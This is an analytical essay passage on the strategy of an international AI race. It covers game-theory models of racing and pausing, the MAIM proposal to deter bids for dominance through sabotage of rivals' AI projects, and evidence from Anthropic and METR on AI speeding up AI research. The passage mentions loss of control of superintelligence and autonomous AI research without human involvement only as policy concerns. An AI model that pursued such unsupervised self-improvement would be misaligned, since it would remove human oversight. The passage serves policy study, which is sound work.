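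Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would race. The United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. Restraint would be better only if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

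The danger to democracy may restrain leaders less than the other two dangers, because those who decide whether to race may expect to control the system themselves.

### A moratorium in each state's interest

Roussel and colleagues try to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to stop racing. Their model, published before peer review, has a frontrunner and a laggard, and each must race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the first state to reach superintelligence raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing when *W* is 1. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but the less capable state sometimes wins by luck.

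The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. The costs are multiples of the value of a safe win.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Role of luck | A mutual pause can hold if *C* is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if *C* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | small | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | small | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each state does best to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race otherwise. Above 8.9 times, both pause whether or not they trust each other. Restraint becomes easier if losing is less bad or if luck plays a larger part.

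Unequal states can also make different choices. Suppose the frontrunner would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice, with the other values as in the first row. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. The frontrunner is still more likely than not to win, and it doesn't want to risk ruin for a slightly better chance. The laggard takes the risk because racing greatly improves its otherwise poor chances.

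The model's "pause" is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium, because a state that pauses can still win superintelligence, at full value and with no danger. A real moratorium would delay the benefits, perhaps for decades, so it would appeal to governments less than these thresholds suggest.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are starting to take the danger more seriously. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks from AI. The United Kingdom, the United States and others then set up AI safety institutes. But a government can sign a declaration or fund an institute without believing that a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. American officials have since made winning an explicit goal,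 and Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan argues that even a very large shared danger does not deter racers. In his model, two states each choose when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe, and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. In the simplest case, the follower gets no share of the prize, so the expected payoffs are:

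- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves *πV* − *I*. The harm from the catastrophe cancels out because each state expects to suffer it whether it leads or follows.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of ruin, the prize is worth 100, deployment subtracts 10 from a state's payoff and a catastrophe subtracts 1,000. Leading is then worth 90 − 100 − 10 = −20, while following is worth −100. A state would lead even though it expects a net loss. If a catastrophe subtracted 10,000, leading would be worth −920 and following −1,000, so leading would still be better by 80.

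Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these figures, it runs from about 11 to about 122 if a catastrophe costs 1,000, and from about 11 to about 1,122 if it costs 10,000. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss. Tan also doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race merely by convincing governments that a larger one would be terrible.

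The probability of catastrophe does not cancel out in the same way, because the leader gets its prize only if the AI is safe. If that probability rose from 10 to 90 percent, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from 11 to 100. According to a shorter version of the argument from the Lowy Institute, states will race even if catastrophe is likely. Under Tan's formula, they will do so only if the prize is large enough.

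A shared danger can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own AI would be safe with 90 percent probability but its rival's with only 80 percent. It then expects to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points by leading. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units, this adds 100 units to the value of leading. Both states can believe their own AI is safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

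### What if racing makes ruin more likely?

The catastrophe drops out of a state's decision only if the chance of ruin is the same whether it races or holds back. Suppose that chance is 10 percent if the state holds back, since its rival might still cause the catastrophe alone, but 30 percent if it races, since both would then take fewer precautions. The expected loss from ruin is 0.1*D* if the state holds back and 0.3*D* if it races, a difference of 0.2*D*. If racing is otherwise worth 80 more than holding back, the state should race only if *D* is below 400. If *D* is 1,000, racing would gain the state 80 but add 200 to its expected loss.

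Tan says that a state's decision to wait does not change the likelihood of catastrophe, but his own formula for safety gives a reason to doubt this. The chance that AGI is safe after *t* years of research is 1 − e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is how fast researchers learn to make it safe. If *λ* is 0.2 a year, the chance of catastrophe is 37 percent after five years and 14 percent after ten. A state that persuaded its rival to wait five more years would therefore cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half. Tan leaves this possibility out because he assumes that if one state does not deploy, the other will.

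In the moratorium model, a state's own choice does affect the danger. If two equal states race under the conditions in the first row of the table, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one of them pauses, the chance falls to about 12 percent, because the state that paused might still win. This reduction is small, so a state will pause alone only if the catastrophe would be extremely harmful.

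Tan's result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues mostly because of timing. Tan explains that they study the choice before a race begins, while he studies a race already under way. Conitzer's game without added risk contains both situations. A player that expects its rival to hold back compares 1 − *r* with 0, so the danger can deter it. If the rival is certain to start, the player compares 1 − *r* with −*r*, and the danger cancels out because *r* is subtracted from both payoffs.

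But Tan's result requires a rival that will go ahead whatever the other state does. Two governments may be competing hard and still be able to slow down if each sees the other slowing down.

### A race in which both sides can slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyse a race of this kind. Two firms develop AI, and each can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, which is below 1. A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a rate *β*. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

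In the simplest version, the rate at which disasters strike is the same however far capability has got ahead of safety. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research advances at half the top speed, the results depend on that rate:

- Below 0.5, the firms cannot keep up a permanent agreement to stay level with safety research, because either would do better by racing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and staying level are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
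- Above 1, racing at full speed in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

If safety research advances at 90 percent of top speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that limit themselves to that speed give up little growth, so a smaller danger is enough to restrain them.

The shared danger affects the leader's decision here because slowing down makes disaster less likely for everyone, including the leader. But if capability is already far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing. Safety would take so long to catch up that the leader would lose a lot of growth by waiting, and would still be exposed to disaster during the wait.

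Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. A firm that races in secret can build a lasting lead before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can restrain each other only if new capabilities become visible soon enough. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information makes a race more dangerous, but players in their older model choose their level of safety only once. Knowing a rival's position can tempt them to cut corners, and they cannot respond later to what the rival does.

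### Making it less attractive to go first

Tan does not expect voluntary pauses to work, because they leave the rewards for racing unchanged. He proposes two ways to change them.

One is liability. Before deploying AGI, a developer would have to deposit money with an independent custodian, and it would lose the deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Only the leader would face this cost, so it would not cancel out. In the example with a 10 percent chance of ruin and a catastrophe that does 1,000 in damage to each side, deployment benefits the two states together only if the prize is above 233. To deter a state from racing for a smaller prize, the deposit would have to be 2,000, twice the damage to each side. A deposit of 500 would still raise the smallest prize worth racing for from 11 to 67.

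Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. In his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, but under his proposal it would lose the deposit simply for skipping certification, so a given deposit would deter more strongly than he calculates. A larger problem is that no authority stands above the United States and China to collect a deposit from them, as a government can from a company.

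The other remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is less bad. If the follower were sure to receive half, neither side would gain by going first. Smaller shares do much less to discourage racing. In the same example, states would wait for a prize of 233 only if the follower received at least about 48 percent. A share of 30 percent would raise the smallest prize worth racing for to only 28.

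The rival would also have to believe the promise. Tan suggests a treaty that guarantees the loser a share, but a winner with a decisive advantage could break the treaty without being punished. Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China benefits after an American victory has the same weakness. A promise to share is easier to believe when the lead is worth less or the loser can still defend itself, but governments also have less reason to race in those cases.

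### What the models leave open

None of these models has payoffs based on how governments have behaved. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 percent risk from surveys of researchers, but they have no measure of how much any government fears a catastrophe compared with defeat. We can use the models to check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and to see which assumptions it depends on, but not to determine whether Washington and Beijing are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

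Public statements also do not show whether AI developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Players in a stag hunt who want to hold back together would be expected to do this, but players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome an agreement that bound everyone, even though each would then be tempted to break it.

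In most of the models, both sides also hold the same view of the danger. Suppose instead that one government thinks *r* is 1/4 in Conitzer's game and the other thinks it is 3/2. The first government will start. The second will still hold back if the risks add up, but if they don't, it will start too, because it expects to suffer the damage anyway. A government that sees little danger could therefore draw a frightened rival into the race.

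Governments are also not single players. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, which may make a quick gain more attractive than avoiding a distant disaster.

Governments that refuse to take the most dangerous step may still prepare for it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Two rivals might agree never to start recursive self-improvement and still compete for the chips, data centres and researchers that would let them start it quickly. Each would have reason to fear a breakout by the other, and therefore reason to keep building.

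## Can threats of sabotage make AI competition stable?

Rivals who fear a breakout could try to make sure it fails. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to do this with AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their view, a state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

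The sabotage could range from secretly disrupting a system's training to physically damaging data centres. The three authors say that, like Cold War strategists, they are describing a standoff that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that threats of sabotage may become the default. The three authors treat the standoff as temporary. If relations improved, states might jointly supervise a slow "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people, and negotiate how to share the benefits.

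### When would a bid for dominance stop paying?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful bid is worth 100 to a state, and that any bid costs it 20, which it cannot recover. Without sabotage, the bid is worth 80. If rivals have a 90 percent chance of stopping it, it is worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, and the state does better not to try. Sabotage deters the bid only if the chance of being stopped is above 80 percent. That chance depends on both whether rivals would dare to act and whether they would succeed. If they would attempt sabotage 70 percent of the time, and it worked in 90 percent of those attempts, they would stop 63 percent of bids, and a bid would still be worth 17.

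Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote their objection that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In the example, halting saves the state only 20. The saving could be even smaller, because much of the project's hardware would also have commercial uses. If it were 5, rivals would have to stop 95 percent of bids for the threat to deter. Sabotage that wrecked profitable data centres would deter more strongly, but it would also be a more serious attack.

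In an essay answering critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for autonomous AI research. These effects would make a race slower or less dangerous, but they wouldn't remove the incentive to race. To argue that the threat would remove it, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on their belief that no state would race at all costs if it expected such a strong response.

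### What rivals would have to be able to do

Rivals would first have to notice the project in time to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the policy's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without a policy of sabotage. Governments would indeed worry about hidden projects anyway, but a government that has promised to act on its suspicions has more opportunities to make a disastrous mistake.

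Rivals would also have to be able to disable the project. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

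The two sides seem to have different tasks in mind. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might well take hundreds of attacks, while stopping one project might take only a few. The case for MAIM is therefore strongest if superintelligence requires one enormous data centre, and weaker if a state can spread the work over many sites.

Both sides would also have to know what would provoke an attack, and AI has no trigger as obvious as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. They add that threats can deter without exact thresholds, and that regular talks could make the limits clearer over time.

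Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the critic David Abecassis, who thinks that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could react. They reply that most projections give months to years, and that if progress were faster, governments could agree on an earlier threshold. That would leave more time to react, but it would also cover more ordinary research. Because a laboratory can hand its work over to AI gradually, governments might also disagree about whether anyone had crossed the threshold. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the major powers are unlikely to agree on limits until they share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

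Finally, the sabotage would have to stay limited. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage an American project would not be believable. Most people also regard training an AI system as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

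Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They want states to agree on a ladder of responses that begins with mild interference, so that a dispute need not escalate straight to missile strikes. They argue that vague threats can work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody knows exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. This example helps their critics at least as much, because if a vague American threat has protected the power grid, it might protect American data centres too.

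### Preventing a capability instead of punishing an attack

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. They conclude that MAIM lacks four of them, including clear thresholds and attribution, and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this is the wrong standard. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so its weapons must survive and it must know who attacked. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's project because the project itself is a threat, so the state doesn't need to survive a first strike and the rival doesn't need to know who was responsible.

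This is a good answer on surviving a first strike, but it doesn't help with thresholds or visibility, which may matter even more when a state has to act before anything has happened to it. The point about attribution also conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal, the use of early, limited sabotage to warn a state that its rivals are alarmed. A government that thinks its training run failed because of a software fault, or blames the wrong country, will not understand the warning.

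Hendrycks and Khoja call their scheme "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses the word more narrowly. A preemptive attack forestalls one the enemy is about to make, while a preventive attack weakens an enemy before a possible later conflict. He notes that preemptive war may be legal and that preventive war usually isn't. Sabotage of an unfinished AI project would normally be preventive, which makes it harder to present as self-defence. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, unlike the United States and China.

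Mazarr thinks MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War standoff. In his view, nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by attacking first, while MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first.

Delay is also riskier under a sabotage scheme than under nuclear deterrence. A government with submarines that would survive an attack can wait during a crisis because it will still be able to retaliate later, but a government that relies on sabotage may lose its chance once the rival's project succeeds, or earlier if the project becomes harder to reach.

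### Should a worried rival strike now or wait?

The bid in the earlier example was worth 100 and cost 20. Suppose that a rival would lose 100 if the bid succeeded, and would lose 30 from any attempt at sabotage because of retaliation and the risk of a wider war. The rival sees a large AI project and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is a bid for dominance. It can try sabotage only once, and an attempt now has a 90 percent chance of working. If the rival waits, it will learn whether the project is a bid for dominance and need not attack if it isn't, but by then an attempt may be less likely to work.

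Striking now has an expected loss of 30 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 34. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.4 × (30 + 0.1 × 100) = 16 if sabotage will work just as well later, but 0.4 × (30 + 0.6 × 100) = 36 if sabotage has only a 40 percent chance of working later.

| Chance that sabotage works later | Rival's expected cost if it strikes now | Rival's expected cost if it waits | Value of making the bid if the rival waits |
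| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 34 | 16 | −10 |
| 60% | 34 | 28 | 20 |
| 40% | 34 | 36 | 40 |

In the first row, the threat works as its supporters hope. A bid for dominance isn't worthwhile, and the rival can take its time. In the second, the rival still waits, but racing has become worthwhile. In the third, the rival does better to strike at once, even though it thinks the project is probably not a bid for dominance. The threat can still discourage racing in this case, since an early strike would make a real bid no longer worth making, but only because the rival is willing to attack on suspicion.

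The second row is also less safe than it looks. If a state gains by racing, its rival has good reason to become more suspicious, and once the rival puts the chance of a real bid above 50 percent, it is better off striking now. A state that expects an early attack whatever it does has less reason to hold back, since restraint no longer protects its data centres. It would want to hide them, defend them or finish sooner.

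Whether MAIM supports both kinds of stability therefore depends on how long sabotage remains effective. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in a commentary that Mazarr quotes, feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's research almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a ladder of milder measures makes the choice less stark than in the example. A limited intervention that delayed the project could give the rival more time to learn the project's purpose. But the victim might then fix the weakness that allowed the sabotage, making the project harder to stop later.

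The LessWrong post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and claims that MAIM does not settle into an equilibrium. That is too sweeping, because restraint is an equilibrium in this example if the rival can always tell a real bid from an ordinary project and has a 90 percent chance of stopping one. The first state would lose 10 by bidding. The rival would attack a real bid, since sabotage would reduce its expected loss from 100 to 40, but would have no reason to attack an ordinary project. The post's concern about miscalculation is better founded, because real governments would have to act with much less information.

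### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller describes three ways a country could dissuade its rivals from attacking its AI projects. It could protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals. Each strategy affects the incentive to race as well as the incentive to attack.

Protection includes active defences, concealment, hardened buildings and software, and spare capacity that lets a country recover. It is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed. Mueller also warns that a low chance of success won't deter attackers if an attempt costs almost nothing.

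Effective protection against sabotage removes the threat on which MAIM depends. Suppose that hardening reduces the chance of successful sabotage to 20 percent. The rival would then lose 30 by attacking and reduce its expected loss from the bid by only 20, so it would not attack even if it were certain that the bid was real. Once the hardening was finished, the bid would again be worth 80 to the state, which would have a strong reason to race.

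A government that starts hardening its data centres against sabotage could provoke an attack. The most dangerous period could be before the work is finished, when sabotage still has a 90 percent chance of working but the rival knows that the chance will soon fall to 20 percent. The rival's expected loss is 34 if it strikes now and 40 if it waits, because it will be unable to do anything useful later.

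For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes hardening and draws a parallel with the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defences. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardened its projects while refusing to negotiate, its rivals could take this as proof of hostile intent. But the state might equally be hardening them because it fears sabotage. Their rule treats an ordinary precaution as evidence of aggression, which makes a security dilemma worse.

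The proposal recommends that countries secure their AI well enough to stop well-funded terrorists, but not the most capable governments. This level would be difficult to maintain, because better software defences tend to keep out both. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable".

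Mueller's second strategy is to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its weaker industry to cripple a stronger one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it had no other way to stop its rivals. A more severe threat raises doubts about whether the victim would carry it out. Retaliation is also a poor deterrent against an attacker who expects to stay hidden.

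In the third row of the table, a believable threat of retaliation would deter the rival from sabotage. If sabotage brought the rival a loss of 60 instead of 30, its expected loss would be 64 from striking now and 40 from doing nothing. Waiting to learn more wouldn't help, because a later attempt would bring the same loss of 60 and reduce the expected loss by only 40. But the state could then make its bid without interference. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might deliberately protect its bid this way by promising massive retaliation, hardening its projects and concealing its progress. They admit that this would be risky, though they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without clear thresholds. Because it would preserve the chance of an American victory, it would also preserve the reason to race.

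The third strategy is to make peace more attractive to the rival. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which began a disastrous war because it was desperate about its future without one. A country ahead in AI might offer technology exchanges, openness about its plans or a share in joint projects. It might even leave its data centres vulnerable on purpose, an idea Mueller takes from *Superintelligence Strategy*. That would reassure a rival only if the rival believed it could damage them enough to prevent misbehaviour. Mueller thinks this would be hard to arrange in the United States, where the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

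He recommends combining the three strategies but says that a country cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability. Some measures avoid this trade-off. For example, being able to identify who carried out a covert attack makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who has not attacked.

### A race in the means of sabotage

MAIM might also shift the arms race to sabotage instead of ending it. *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to expand their arsenals of cyberattacks for disabling threatening AI projects. It measures success partly by the number of critical undisclosed software flaws that could cripple a major AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly calls it fortunate that states can improve their ability to watch and sabotage each other.

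Whenever one side improves its means of sabotage, the other has a reason to improve its defences, which in turn gives the first side a reason to find new means. This competition might be cheaper and safer than a race to superintelligence. But a rival could not be sure that a government would use its tools only against AI projects. Tools for breaking into a well-guarded data centre might also help in attacking a power grid or a military command system, and fear of such attacks could encourage a rival to build up its nuclear forces.

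### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes a different arrangement, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence about each other's progress and keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would protect and disperse their AI systems and prepare their societies for serious disruption. These measures would make each country harder to disable and leave it able to respond, as nuclear forces that can survive a first strike do.

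Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and ways to counter new military uses of AI. They state that their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

These proposals should reduce the temptation to strike early, since neither side could expect an attack to achieve much. They do less to discourage racing. Mazarr's version requires continued investment to keep up, and a rival may feel obliged to match it. The proposals could still indirectly weaken the incentive to race, because a country that expects to withstand whatever its rival invents has less to fear from coming second.

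Hendrycks and Khoja would be sceptical of the promises, since they argue that Russia, for example, would not rely on American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful use. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough. His larger disagreement with them is about speed. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so that no country would have a chance to gain absolute dominance all at once. If so, a government can adapt to its rival's advances as they come, and neither side needs to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country could go from a lead of months to an overwhelming advantage soon after it automated its research. In that case resilience might not save the country that had fallen behind, and its leaders would have far more reason to strike before it was too late.

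## Does a lead in AI grow or disappear?

Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree about sabotage largely because they disagree about how fast a leading country could extend its lead. The case for racing depends on the same question. If a lead in AI grows, a country that starts late may never catch up, so it has a strong reason to start now. If a lead disappears within months, a country can let its rival go first and follow later at lower cost.

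### A simple model of the gap

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leader is 10 points ahead of a follower on some index of AI capability. Being ahead helps the leader's research, which widens the gap by a certain percentage each month. The follower copies, steals or rediscovers the leader's work, which narrows the gap by another percentage. The net monthly change is the first percentage minus the second.

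If leading widens the gap by 10 percent a month and catching up narrows it by 15 percent, the gap shrinks by 5 percent a month, and a 10-point lead falls to 5 points in about 14 months. If the rates are reversed, the lead grows to 20 points in the same time.

A small error in either rate can change the answer. With rates of 12 and 13 percent, the gap takes nearly six years to halve, but an analyst who knew each rate only to within two percentage points could not tell whether it was growing or shrinking.

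Whether a lead grows or shrinks affects how much a government loses by waiting. If the gap doubles every 14 months, a point of advantage gained today becomes two points, so the government has more reason to hurry than if the gap halves and the point soon becomes half a point. Nobody has measured either rate directly, but there is some evidence on each.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

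Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did 26 percent of the measured work at this level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at AL5.

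Anthropic compiled these figures itself from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company admitted there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. If review still takes people a fifth of the time that all the research originally took, research can go at most five times as fast, however quickly AI does everything else.

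Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. A newer estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is higher. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October and published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The speed-up on Anthropic's own index of tests was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

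METR was sure that faster growth in compute did not explain the change, and it attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than a doubling, so the two findings may be compatible.

There are reasons for caution about METR's estimate. The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure it collected, which came from informal polls where employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. They answered with little thought, and speeding up employees does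 not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR studied only one company, which is the larger problem when judging the gap between rivals. Other developers also use AI in their research, including models that Anthropic sells. A leader's use of AI widens the gap only to the extent that its unreleased models, or its ways of using them, are better than what its rivals have.

### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

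AI can speed up research for a while without setting off a runaway process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would keep speeding up its own progress even with no further growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs, and calculates how strong the feedback would have to be for that to happen.

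They trace a small increase in research effort around the loop. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach a given capability. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which suggests that 1 percent more effort eventually yields about 1 percent more efficiency. That efficiency gain adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. If each point makes research 15 percent more productive, 0.065 points add about 1 percent to research effort, which matches the original increase. If each point raises productivity by more than 15 percent, the resulting increase is larger than the original one.

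Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual return has been about 9 percent a point. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive, which is another of the laboratory's own figures. Studies had found no clear benefit in early 2025, and Claude had since gained 16 points on the index, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so on average the loop seems to have been too weak to sustain itself.

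But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had no effect on productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point raised productivity by about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, each recent point raised it by 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

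A loop below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. Suppose two developers are identical except that one has 20 percent more researchers and chips for experiments, and neither learns from the other. The table extends Cunningham and colleagues' calculation to show how much more efficient the leader's algorithms eventually become.

| Research gain from each capability point | Leader's eventual efficiency, as a multiple of the follower's |
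| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.2 |
| 9% | 1.6 |
| 12% | 2.3 |
| 14% | 7.6 |
| More than about 15% | no limit |

At 9 percent the lead grows and then levels off, so a government that starts slightly behind would stay behind but would not keep falling further back. Near the threshold, a modest advantage in resources becomes a large one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress accelerated in this way, even small differences in technical skill between companies or states could become large differences in power.

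### What could slow the leader down?

The speed of the feedback depends on how long each round takes as well as how strong the feedback is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, highlights the length of each round, which it calls the generation time. If each round doubles capability, capability grows fourfold in a year with six-month rounds and about 4,000-fold with one-month rounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly includes the delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive, and allows for further improvements becoming harder to find.

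In some economic models of self-improvement, capability approaches infinity by a certain date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time between generations falls towards zero quickly enough, which he considers highly unlikely. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but a better training method takes months to develop, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. The quickest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of the process, so they would soon run out.

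He thinks progress might instead go through several phases. It would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a steady but much faster rate, and then level off near some limit. He also expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

The incentive to race depends just as much on what happens to that gap at the end. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every four months, then every month for a year, and then stops at a ceiling. A follower takes the same path four months later. At first the leader is twice as capable. Its advantage grows to 16 times in the first four months of the fast year and stays there for the other eight. Four months after the leader reaches the ceiling, the follower catches up. A temporary lead like this would justify a desperate race only if the leader could use it to gain something permanent, and Fearon doubts it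 could do that against a nuclear power.

The acceleration might also end much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. If two necessary steps use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the total halves and can't fall further until something improves the other step. A program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient. A follower could close the gap while the leader was stuck.

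AI may also improve mainly in areas where a computer can easily check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A country could then have a huge lead in software but only a small one in biology, manufacturing or military planning. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during its visit.

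### How far behind are the followers?

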